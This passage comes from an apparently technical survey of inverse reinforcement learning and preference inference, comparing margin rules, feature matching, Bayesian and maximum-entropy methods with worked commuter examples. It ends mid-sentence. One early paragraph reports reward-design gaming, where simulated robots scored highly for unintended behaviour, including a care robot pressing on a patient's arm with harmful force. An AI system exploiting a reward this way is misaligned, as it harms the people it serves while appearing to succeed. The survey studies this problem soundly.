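# Inferring human preferences from observed behaviour: algorithms derived from a model of choice and heuristic rules

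## The inference problem and the two kinds of method

Preference inference uses a record of what a person or system does to work out what they want. A shop does this crudely when it guesses from past purchases what a customer would like next. The person or system that acts is the observed agent, and the person or algorithm that infers the agent's preferences is the observer. Some methods derive the inference from a probability model of how preferences produce actions. Others apply a rule that seems sensible, such as choosing the preferences under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by the widest margin.

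Economists and computer scientists have worked on this problem largely separately. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both the economists' work on people's choices over time among a limited set of options and the computer scientists' work on what they call inverse reinforcement learning. The two fields use nearly the same mathematics for different purposes. Economists mostly want to predict what people would do under a new tax or price, while computer scientists mostly want to give a machine a goal it can pursue. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir) draws a similar distinction within computer science, between learning preferences for their own sake and learning them to acquire an expert's skill.

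### Why observers look at actions

Even specialists find it hard to write down what they want, though this would be simpler than inferring it from behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and someone has to supply the reward function, the rule that scores each situation and action. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng gave the example of driving, where a driver balances several wishes at once and it is difficult to state exactly how one trades off against another. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), eight research teams described how they had arrived at their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted them by hand until the car learned to drive acceptably.

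Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, studied this kind of tinkering by asking 11 practitioners to set eight weights in the reward function of a simulated lunar lander. All of them saw pairs of landings and knew which landing in each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw a running score for how well their weights reproduced the expert's preferences. Landers trained on the reward functions of those six touched down on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other participants. The averages are uncertain because the groups were small, but the tuning was clearly laborious. Participants changed their weights 50 times on average without the score and 44 times with it.

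Language models can now do much of this work, and the reward functions they write typically outperform those that people write. The difficulty now lies in describing the task, because people who ask for walking don't think to specify that the robot should face forwards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems on simulated robots and reports high scores for behaviour that nobody intended. A humanoid that hopped along facing backwards earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's own reward for walking. A care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

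Asking people directly about their preferences works better than many psychologists have believed, but not well enough to make observation unnecessary. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, found lower average correlations, between 0.34 and 0.54, in four studies of school choice. In 16 to 21% of decisions, the weights people stated would have favoured a different school from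 the weights inferred from their choices. Measurement noise explains part of the mismatch between stated and inferred weights, because even simulated participants with perfect self-knowledge reached a correlation of only 0.79 in the first study, compared with 0.52 for real participants.

In both papers, the researchers measured people's self-knowledge against preferences inferred from choices, so the results depend on what they assumed about how people choose. Morris and colleagues allowed for shortcuts, such as attending to a single attribute, and found that only 40% of participants weighed every attribute. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they probably misjudged people's self-knowledge.

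In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that people care about much more than they can ever show through their actions, so an observer has to infer the rest from a small sample. He proposes that values have a rational structure, which lets an observer infer some of them from others.

An observer who only wants to reproduce behaviour can skip preferences and copy the actions, which computer scientists call imitation learning. This works well while circumstances stay the same. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so there is little past data on how Danes would buy cars if the tax were low. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and then simulated other taxes. They estimated that lowering the tax on new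 cars and raising the tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. On a far larger scale, Barnes and colleagues (2024) used a model with 360 million parameters to infer route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### Terms for sequential choice

A driver crossing a town makes a series of choices, each of which affects what she can do next. The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). Its *states* are the situations the agent can be in (here, the junctions), and its *actions* are the options in each state (the roads out). The *transition probability* p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, regardless of what happened before s. For example, a left turn might lead to the bridge nine times in ten and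 to a diversion otherwise. The *reward function* r(s, a) scores each action in each state, for example by deducting one point per minute on the road. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, so a delay three junctions ahead counts for less than the same delay now.

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state: at the church, say, left four times in five and right otherwise. The *value of an action*, written Q(s, a), adds what the action earns at once to what the agent can expect afterwards:

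Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available there. Suppose turning left at the church takes five minutes and leads to a junction worth −10, while turning right takes two minutes and leads to one worth −20. With γ = 0.9, turning left has the value −5 + 0.9 × (−10) = −14, and turning right has the value −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20. A driver who minds every minute therefore turns left, even though that road is slower. An observer who looked only at that stretch would wrongly conclude that she prefers slower roads.

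*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the problem of finding the reward function when the observer knows the rest of the MDP and has a record of behaviour. A navigation company faces this problem if it has a map, traffic data and a log of trips but does not know how its drivers weigh time against tolls. The observer also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. If a driver always takes the best action, a single left turn at the church rules out every reward function that favours right. If she sometimes errs, as under the Boltzmann choice rule, which makes better actions more likely but not certain, the same turn only makes those reward functions less likely. Even a perfect record fits many reward functions, including one that scores everything equally.

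### Derived algorithms and heuristic rules

Many reward functions fit the observed behaviour, so every IRL method needs a way to choose among them. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the field as using "a variety of heuristics and simplifying assumptions" to do this.

A *derived algorithm* follows from a stated behavioural model by probability theory. In the Bayesian version the observer writes down two things. The prior, P(R), says how plausible each reward function R is before any data arrive. The likelihood, P(D | R), says how probable the observed behaviour D would be if the agent had that reward function. Bayes' rule then fixes the answer up to a constant:

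P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R)

Anyone who dislikes the answer has to find fault with the prior, the likelihood or the arithmetic.

A *heuristic rule* sets a criterion for picking a reward function without deriving it from a model of choice. Ng and Russell proposed an early one in 2000. Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* summarises it as selecting the reward function that maximises the difference in value between the expert's policy and the second-best policy. No account of human decision-making implies that people's real preferences are the ones that maximise this difference.

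A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask whether one can state, check and change the assumptions separately from the computation. For example, IRL normally assumes that a user of a film recommendation service chooses about as well as she can by her own standards. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that a user may still be discovering her tastes, and may try a range of genres before she settles on thrillers. With a derived algorithm, the observer can write out the old assumption, compare it with the early viewing record, replace it with a model of a learning user and derive the inference again. A margin rule has no stated assumption to replace, though the observer can change the size of the margin and see whether the output looks better.

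Bishop (2013), in *Model-based machine learning*, made this separation a design goal for machine learning in general, so that someone edits the model and software generates the matching inference procedure. One benefit is that faults are easier to trace. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes two faults, a model that fails to capture what people want and a poor approximation to the model. Morris and colleagues tested for the second in their study of homes and films by simulating choosers with known weights and confirming that their fitting procedure recovered those weights from the simulated choices. This checks the computation, but not whether real people choose the way the simulated ones did.

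The same limit applies to derivations in general. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) calls the justification available to this type of algorithm "model-relative justification". Given the model, the algorithm is a reasonable way to learn from the data, but the model itself needs separate support, which for preference inference means evidence about how people choose.

The two kinds of method differ only in degree. Choi and Kim proved that five earlier IRL algorithms, including margin rules, each return the most probable reward function under some prior and some likelihood. To construct the likelihood, they multiply the algorithm's measure of fit to the data by a constant and exponentiate the result. This reveals hidden assumptions, such as one margin method's Gaussian prior, which favours small weights. But almost any score can be exponentiated, so the construction is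 not evidence that anyone actually chooses according to the resulting likelihood.

Derived algorithms also involve some arbitrary choices. Economists' models usually assume that the unobserved influences on a choice follow an extreme value distribution. Rawat and Rust explain its appeal largely by convenience, since it yields simple formulas where the more familiar normal distribution would require heavy computation. After applying Bayes' rule, the researcher must still choose which summary of the result to report. Choi and Kim show in a five-state example that the average of the plausible reward functions and the single most probable one can lead to different actions. The behavioural model does not determine which to use.

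### Interpretability, predictability and robustness

Where a method came from matters less to its users than how it behaves, and three questions bring that out.

A method is interpretable if a person can read what it inferred and see why. "She will pay 30 cents to save a minute" is easy to read, but the 360 million parameters of the Google Maps model are not. Closely related methods could produce both results, so interpretability depends as much on the form of the reward function as on the algorithm. To see why the method inferred 30 cents, a person would also need to trace that figure back to the trips that produced it.

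A method is predictable if people can tell, at least roughly, what it will yield from a given set of data before it runs. For example, if the log gains ten trips on which the driver paid a toll to save time, we expect the estimated value of a minute to rise. A method that sometimes lowers it is hard to rely on, even if its average accuracy is good.

Another question is whether the method is robust, meaning that its results remain reliable when its assumptions are somewhat wrong. Suppose the driver takes a longer route on Fridays to pass a bakery that the map does not show. A robust method would slightly misjudge how much she values speed, while a fragile one might conclude that she likes traffic. A method can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, a short formula may be easy to read and its output easy to predict, even if it rests on a very inaccurate model of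 human choice.

### A traveller and two routes

The following example has a single unknown, so methods can be compared by hand. On each of four mornings a traveller chooses between two routes to work. Route A is free and takes 30 minutes. Route B has a $4 toll and takes 20 minutes. The traveller takes A three times and B once.

The observer knows the toll and the travel times, and assumes that only these matter to the traveller. The observer doesn't know v, the dollar value of a minute to this traveller, which is the same on all four mornings. Each morning is a separate choice with no later states to plan for, so a route's score is its *utility*, the usual word for reward in one-off choices. In dollars, route A has a utility of −30v and route B a utility of −4 − 20v. A is therefore worth 4 − 10v dollars more than B, which is negative if v is above $0.40. The observer has to infer v from three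 mornings on A and one on B.

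## Rules based on margins, matched features and weighted signals

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out exactly which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. They then used a margin rule to choose among those functions.

### The widest margin

Ng and Russell's basic case gives each state a reward r(s) and assumes that the observer knows the agent's whole policy. To check a candidate reward function, the observer first works out what each state is worth to someone who follows that policy:

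V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, observed action) V(s′)

This gives one linear equation per state, which a computer can solve directly. The observer then requires, for every state and every alternative action a, that

Σ p(s′ | s, observed action) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

In words, no alternative action may lead to better states on average. The reward of the current state cancels out because the agent receives it whichever action she takes.

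A reward function that gives everything the same score, such as zero, fits any behaviour because every state is then worth the same, so the two sides are always equal.

To exclude such answers, Ng and Russell look for the reward function with the largest total margin. The margin in a state is the gap between the left side of the inequality and the right side for the best alternative. They subtract a penalty on large rewards, which favours reward functions that are zero in most states. They also cap the size of each reward, because doubling every reward doubles every margin and the total could otherwise grow without limit. The whole problem is then a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly:

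maximise Σ margin(s) − λ Σ |r(s)|

subject to the inequalities above and −r_max ≤ r(s) ≤ r_max

Ng and Russell call their criteria "natural heuristics". They also note that other heuristics may be useful, according to *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to the field.

A small example shows how much the heuristics contribute to the answer. Suppose a woman can be at home or in the park, decides each hour where to spend the next one, and always decides on the park. The inequalities require only that r(park) is at least as large as r(home). The margin in each of the two states works out as r(park) − r(home), so the program maximises

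2(r(park) − r(home)) − λ(|r(park)| + |r(home)|)

If rewards are capped at an absolute value of 1 and λ is below 2, the method assigns 1 to the park and −1 to home, the strongest preference the cap allows. If λ is above 2, it assigns zero to both, implying that she has no preference. Her behaviour provides no basis for choosing between a λ of 1.9 and one of 2.1.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker prove that such a threshold always exists. They suggest setting λ just below it to get the simplest reward function that is not zero everywhere. This choice of λ is a convention and gives no evidence of how strongly anyone prefers the park.

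The method is fast and can work well on clean data. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a 16-by-16 grid in which each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, and they supplied the complete optimal policy. The inferred rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and a random guess scores about 0. The best policy under the inferred rewards agreed with the true policy in 94% of states. The computation took 1.65 seconds, while other methods generally need minutes on a grid of that size.

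The method needs less computation partly because it gets the state values directly from the observed policy. Most IRL methods have to solve the MDP repeatedly as they search for a reward function, which Rawat and Rust identify as a main obstacle in large problems. The linear program is also convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one. Zhu and colleagues value this for psychology and neuroscience, where later experiments may depend on an inferred reward function that other laboratories need to reproduce.

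Inconsistent behaviour causes more trouble. If an animal heads for food in the morning and water in the afternoon, and the states do not record the time, the inequalities may conflict so badly that the program returns a reward of zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues therefore cut the record into stretches and infer a separate reward function for each. They demonstrate this with a simulated snake chasing a target that jumps to a random square whenever the snake catches it. They told the program when the target had moved, whereas an observer of a real animal would first have to work out where to cut the record.

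*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) relaxes the inequalities instead. A demonstrated route should score higher than each alternative by a margin that grows with the difference between the two, for example with the number of squares on the alternative that the demonstrator did not visit. A near-copy of the route may score almost as well, but a completely different route should score much worse. The method penalises violations but allows them, so one odd demonstration does not force every reward to zero. After training on a single path drawn on a satellite image, the planner learned to follow roads in another part of the map. A different training path taught it to stay hidden among trees.

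Ratliff and colleagues wanted to reproduce behaviour and took no position on whether the demonstrator has a real reward function. This is reasonable for someone who needs good routes for a robot and has no theory of the person who drew the examples. But *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* reports that their method lacks Fisher consistency, and proposes a later margin method that has it. A method without Fisher consistency may not learn the intended behaviour even under ideal learning conditions.

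The traveller's four mornings show what a margin rule does with mixed behaviour. Route A is worth 4 − 10v dollars more than route B. Each of the three mornings on A therefore has a margin of 4 − 10v, and the morning on B has the same margin with the opposite sign. The total is

3(4 − 10v) − (4 − 10v) = 2(4 − 10v)

If v can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, this total is largest at v = 0. The rule implies that the traveller places no value on time, even though the traveller once paid $4 to save ten minutes. (The calculation drops the requirement that every single choice be optimal, which only v = 0.40 would satisfy.)

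The rule implicitly assumes that a larger advantage for the chosen route always explains the choice better. Because the total is linear in v, the rule always picks one end of the permitted range. Fifty-one mornings on A and 49 on B would also give v = 0, while one morning on A and three on B would give v = 1, or a dollar a minute. If the observer had allowed negative values, the rule would have picked the most negative one, which would mean that the person likes delays.

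Requiring a margin and penalising violations gives a less extreme answer, but the observer's choice of margin determines that answer. Suppose the observer wants the chosen route to win by $1 each morning, penalises any shortfall in proportion to its size, and puts a negligible penalty on v. The best value is then v = 0.30, at which A wins by exactly $1. A required margin of $2 would give v = 0.20.

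Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argue in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that margin methods have serious drawbacks when no reward function makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They think this happens often, because people make mistakes and the observer's model leaves out things those people care about. In these cases, a margin rule still treats the noisy demonstration as clearly better than the alternatives.

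Ziebart and colleagues compared methods on 7,403 trips by taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, measuring how much of each driver's actual route a method predicted. Predicting the fastest route matched 72.4% of the distance on average. Ratliff and colleagues' margin method matched 75.3%, and Ziebart and colleagues' model of noisy choice matched 78.8%. The margin method therefore picked up something about the drivers' preferences. Although it tolerates violations of the margin, it improved on the fastest-route prediction by less than half as much as the model of noisy choice did.

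### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng avoided the choice among reward functions altogether. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which are measurable properties of a state, such as whether a car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit something:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The observer knows the features φ but not the weights w. For any policy, the observer can add up how much of each feature the agent can expect to encounter, discounting later steps by γ. These feature totals form a list μ, and the policy's expected reward is w · μ, each total multiplied by its weight. Two policies with the same totals therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. If the totals differ only slightly, so do the rewards:

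|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

This holds when the two lists of totals lie within a distance ε of each other and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The algorithm searches for a policy that meets the condition:

1. Average the expert's feature totals over the demonstrations, and start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
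3. If that margin is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, a person can pick a satisfactory policy from the collection, or a computer can find the mixture of policies whose totals come closest to the expert's. An agent using a mixture picks one policy at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout.

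Abbeel and Ng prove that the search ends after a limited number of rounds and that a limited number of demonstrations is enough. Their bound on demonstrations is very cautious. With 15 features, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the highest possible total reward, it requires about 19,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence. In their driving simulator, which also had 15 features, a single two-minute demonstration was enough to reproduce each of five driving styles, at least to the eye, including one that consisted of hitting as many other cars as possible.

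The guarantee is also fairly robust to missing features. If the traveller likes a bakery on route B and no feature records it, the learned policy may do worse than the traveller by the traveller's own standards, but the loss is at most proportional to how much the bakery matters.

Abbeel and Ng say that none of this identifies the reward function. In one of the five styles, the driver stayed in the middle lane for the whole two minutes and ignored other cars. The weights behind the learned policy were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right. The driver never entered the left or right lane, so these weights don't show that the driver disliked the right lane almost twice as much as the left. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a better interpretation, treating such weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found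 so far.

The same thing happens with the traveller if the features are dollars and minutes and both weights are unknown. The four mornings average $1 and 27.5 minutes. Suppose the algorithm starts with the policy of always taking A, which costs nothing and takes 30 minutes. The traveller spends more money and less time than that policy would, so the weights that best separate the two reward both paying tolls and saving time. The best policy under those weights is always to take B. A mixture of 75% A and 25% B then reproduces both averages exactly, so the algorithm stops, and the only weights it has used to find a new policy are ones that treat tolls as a benefit.

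This does no harm if the aim is to commute as well as the traveller does. The mixture scores −1 − 27.5v per morning, the same as the traveller, for any v. But it also repeats the traveller's mistakes. If a minute is really worth 20 cents, always taking A would score −6, while the mixture scores −6.5.

To infer v, an observer has to assume more. If the traveller never errs but takes both routes, they must find the routes equally good, so 4 − 10v = 0 and v = 0.40. The proportions don't affect this estimate, so 99 mornings on A and one on B would also give 0.40, even if the one trip on B was a mistake.

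The difference between v = 0 and v = 0.40 matters when circumstances change. If the toll fell to $3, a traveller with v = 0.40 would take B every day, while one with v = 0 would still take A. The 75/25 mixture gives no basis for predicting which route a traveller would take at the new toll.

Ziebart and colleagues also point out that many different mixtures can match the same totals. Suppose a third route has a $2 toll and takes 25 minutes. Splitting the mornings evenly between A and this new route also averages $1 and 27.5 minutes, so a learner could match the traveller's totals exactly without ever taking B. Feature matching gives no reason to prefer either mixture, which led Ziebart and colleagues to maximum-entropy inference.

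### Weights set by hand

Recommender systems often use a weighted sum too, but their designers choose the weights by hand. The system predicts how likely a user is to click on a post, like it, reply to it and so on, multiplies each probability by a weight and ranks posts by the total. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's system used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

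Such a score takes little computation, and its designers can easily foresee the direct effect of changing a weight. Choosing the weights is harder. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 5. A post that 20% of users would like and 1% would reply to scores 0.25, and ranks below a post that 5% would like and 10% would reply to, which scores 0.55. If a reply counted for only 1 point, the first post would rank higher, with 0.21 against 0.15. The right weight for a reply depends on how often people reply because they value a post and how often they reply because it makes them angry.

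Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat inferring what users value from their behaviour as a measurement problem. Social scientists measure things they cannot observe, such as political ideology, by specifying how these relate to things they can observe. Milli, Belli and Hardt likewise introduce a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values the item and 0 otherwise, and rank items by the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did.

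To connect V to behaviour, they need to assume what one action means. They chose clicking Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that users almost never value a tweet on which they click it. This assumption helps to interpret other actions. As a simplified example, suppose users click the button on 10% of the tweets they do not value and never on tweets they do value. If they click it on 4% of the tweets they reply to, then they do not value 40% of those tweets. If they click it on 1% of the tweets they retweet, then they do not value 10% of those, so a retweet is better evidence of value than a reply.

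The full model allows the click rate to vary with the user's other actions, and solves a pair of equations for each pattern of behaviour. Its assumptions are explicit:

- The button carries information about value, whatever else the user did.
- Clicking the button does not influence the user's other recorded actions.
- Once a user has clicked the button, the actions that led up to the click reveal nothing more about value.

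With data from millions of users, the model rated a retweet as stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as stronger evidence than a click. It can also account for combinations of actions, whereas a weighted sum gives a reply the same credit whether or not the user also liked the tweet.

Some of the model's inputs still rest on judgement. To estimate how valuing a tweet affects the actions that lead up to a "See less often" click, Milli, Belli and Hardt compared random recommendations with those made by an algorithm, and assumed what share of each group users valued. They call this step heuristic and warn that it can mislead. For example, if the earlier algorithm was optimised for clicks, users may have clicked more on its recommendations without valuing them more. A critic can find and dispute this assumption more easily than any behind a bare weight of 5 for replies. The result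 is also difficult to test, because engagement figures cannot show whether the model measures value if engagement and value differ. The researchers therefore relied on a qualitative assessment.

Later evidence from Twitter confirms that what users engage with can differ from what they want to see. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw both sets mixed together and reported, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

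The tweets that the ranking selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Users did not prefer the political tweets that it selected. Yet earlier randomised experiments at Twitter had found that the engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so an observer who relied on time spent would have concluded that users preferred that ranking. The audit tested the ranking system as a whole, so it cannot show whether better weights would have made the selections match users' preferences.

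The researchers also simulated a ranking based on what users said they wanted. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based ranking, but it may have favoured tweets that agreed with users' existing views.

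## Bayesian and maximum-entropy inference from a model of noisy choice

Margin rules handle the traveller's four mornings badly because no value of time makes both the free route and the toll route clearly the best choice. A model of noisy choice predicts mixed choices like these. It gives every option some probability of being chosen and better options a higher probability, so the proportion of mornings on each route is evidence of how much better one route is than the other.

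### The Boltzmann choice rule

The usual model of this kind is the Boltzmann choice rule, which economists call logit and computer scientists call softmax:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in state s, so the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. For the driver at the church, turning left was worth −14 and turning right −20. If β is 0, she picks at random. If β is 0.1, she turns left 65% of the time, and if β is 1, she does so 99.8% of the time.

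Only differences in value matter, so adding 100 to both actions changes nothing. Doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling β, which means that the observer has to fix one of the two scales. For the traveller, we measure utility in dollars and set β = 1. Route A is worth 4 − 10v dollars more than route B, so

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4 − 10v)))

The probability of the whole record, three mornings on A and one on B, is P(A)³ × (1 − P(A)). Here it is for several values of a minute:

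| v (dollars per minute) | P(A) | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.017 |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.081 |
| 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.105 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.0015 |

The *maximum likelihood* estimate is the value of v that makes the record most probable. At this value, P(A) equals the observed share of three quarters, so 4 − 10v = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and v ≈ 0.29. The record is about a sixth as probable under the simple margin rule's answer, v = 0.

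Unlike the earlier rules, this estimate changes predictably with the proportions. Nine mornings on A and one on B would give 0.18, while 51 on A and 49 on B would give almost exactly 0.40. Four hundred mornings in the original proportions would leave the estimate at 0.29 but cut its standard error from about 0.12 to 0.01. The model also predicts that if the toll fell to $3, the traveller would take A on about 52% of mornings. These results depend on β. With β = 2, the original four mornings would give v ≈ 0.35.

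An observer with some prior knowledge can use Bayes' rule instead. Suppose the observer is sure that v is either 0.20 or 0.60 and initially thinks both equally likely. A morning on A is 7.4 times as probable if v is 0.20 as it is if v is 0.60, and the reverse holds for a morning on B. One morning on A cancels the morning on B, and the other two multiply the odds that v is 0.20 by 7.4² ≈ 55. The posterior probability that v is 0.20 is therefore 55/56, or about 0.98.

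### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir applied the same reasoning to sequential choice in 2007. They assume that the agent is trying to maximise total reward, rather than experimenting, and that the agent's policy stays the same over time. Given a reward function R, each observed action then counts as separate evidence, and the likelihood of the record D is a product over the observed states and actions:

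P(D | R) = Π [exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, b))]

Q* is the value of taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards, if R is the true reward function. Ramachandran and Amir abbreviate the denominator to a constant, and Choi and Kim write it out in full. The denominator matters because it changes with the reward function. For the traveller, the product of the numerators alone is exp(−4 − 110v), which is largest at the lowest v the observer allows. Because every route takes time, the product would be largest there whichever routes the traveller took.

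Multiplying the likelihood by a prior gives a posterior distribution over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir wanted a full distribution because a typical record of behaviour has several possible explanations. If an agent keeps returning to one state, that state may be rewarding in itself, or it may lead to another state that is.

The prior can express what the observer knows about the setting. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows only the range of possible rewards. For a task with a few goals, they suggest a prior that favours rewards near the top and bottom of the range. They also designed a prior for adventure games, in which similar situations tend to have similar rewards.

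The posterior rarely has a formula that anyone can solve, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with a procedure they call PolicyWalk:

1. Start with a random reward function and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a small change to the reward function.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal. If not, repair it, which usually takes only a few steps.
4. Accept the change if it makes the posterior probability higher. If it makes it lower, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old.
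5. Return to step 2, and keep a record of the reward functions visited.

After enough steps, the procedure visits each region of reward functions roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the samples estimates the posterior mean. An observer who has to act on the agent's behalf can use this mean reward function to choose a policy. Because a fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards, the best policy for the mean reward function also has the highest expected value under the posterior.

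Ramachandran and Amir proved that the sampling is fast under a uniform prior, but only for very small rewards. With rewards that small and β fixed, the data can change the relative probability of two reward functions by no more than a constant factor, so the proof covers only cases in which the data provide weak evidence.

Ramachandran and Amir compared Bayesian IRL with Ng and Russell's method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. They simulated two agents, one that had learned a slightly suboptimal policy by trial and error and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both agents, Bayesian IRL recovered rewards substantially closer to the true ones and produced better policies. Neither agent was built to follow the Boltzmann rule, so the advantage did not depend on an exact match between the model and the behaviour.

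Choi and Kim later tested several methods on grids where moves failed 30% of the time, using ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. On a 24-by-24 grid with 36 unknown weights, the learned policies fell short of the expert's value by an average of 10.74 for maximum margin planning, 1.38 for Bayesian IRL with a uniform prior and sampled averages, and 0.13 when Choi and Kim kept the same likelihood and prior but searched for the single most probable reward function. They attribute the margin method's poor result to the small amount of data.

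The gap between 1.38 and 0.13 comes entirely from how the researchers summarised and computed the posterior. The gap was not consistent, and on a 32-by-32 grid with 64 weights the sampled average did better, with a shortfall of 0.35 against 1.63. Sampling also becomes slow as problems grow, so *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a faster approximation.

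### The prior behind the margin rule

The Bayesian formula also helps to explain Ng and Russell's rule. Taking logarithms turns the product of likelihood and prior into a sum:

log P(R | D) = log P(D | R) + log P(R) + constant

A *Laplacian* prior makes the probability of a reward r proportional to exp(−|r| / 2σ), where σ sets how quickly the probability falls as |r| grows. The logarithm of this prior, summed over the states, is −Σ |r(s)| / 2σ plus a constant. Ng and Russell subtract a penalty of the same form, λ Σ |r(s)|, from the total margin. Ramachandran and Amir state without proof that, if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior.

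Ng and Russell introduced the penalty to favour simple reward functions. It is equivalent to a prior under which most states have rewards close to zero and the rewards of different states are independent. This prior is plausible for a maze with one exit, but it describes a driver who dislikes every minute of travel poorly, because every road then has a negative reward.

The correspondence is less convincing for the other term. The two methods agree exactly only if the log-likelihood rises in proportion to the margin, but under the Boltzmann rule it levels off because no probability can exceed 1. For the woman who always chooses the park, the linear program put the difference in reward between park and home at either 2 or 0, depending on λ. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the most probable difference is about 1.1 if the observer has seen her choose once in each place,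 and it shrinks gradually as the prior becomes stronger. The Laplacian prior accounts for the margin rule's preference for simple rewards, but the Boltzmann model does not support the rule's all-or-nothing answers.

### Maximum-entropy inference

Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing, from the policies that match the observed feature totals, the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. For a single choice, entropy is −Σ p(a) log p(a), which is 0 for a certain choice and 0.69 for an even choice between two options. A policy with lower entropy would favour some actions more than the features justify.

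In the earlier example with a third route, which costs $2 and takes 25 minutes, a 75/25 mixture of A and B matches the traveller's averages with an entropy of 0.56, and an even mixture of A and the third route matches them with an entropy of 0.69. The maximum entropy among matching mixtures is 0.90, reached only by taking A on 61.6% of mornings, the third route on 26.8% and B on 11.6%.

To find such a policy in general, we attach a multiplier w to each feature constraint. For a single choice, the quantity to maximise is

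−Σ p(a) log p(a) + w · (Σ p(a)φ(a) − μ) + c(Σ p(a) − 1)

Here φ(a) lists the features of option a, μ is the observed average, and c keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to p(a) to zero gives −log p(a) − 1 + w · φ(a) + c = 0, and therefore

p(a) ∝ exp(w · φ(a))

This is the Boltzmann rule, with the multipliers as reward weights. It has no separate β because scaling w has the same effect as scaling β. The derivation started from feature totals and entropy and used no assumption about how the agent makes decisions.

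Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended the derivation to sequences of choices with random outcomes. They add up the entropy of each choice given only what the agent knows when making it. This sum is the *causal entropy*:

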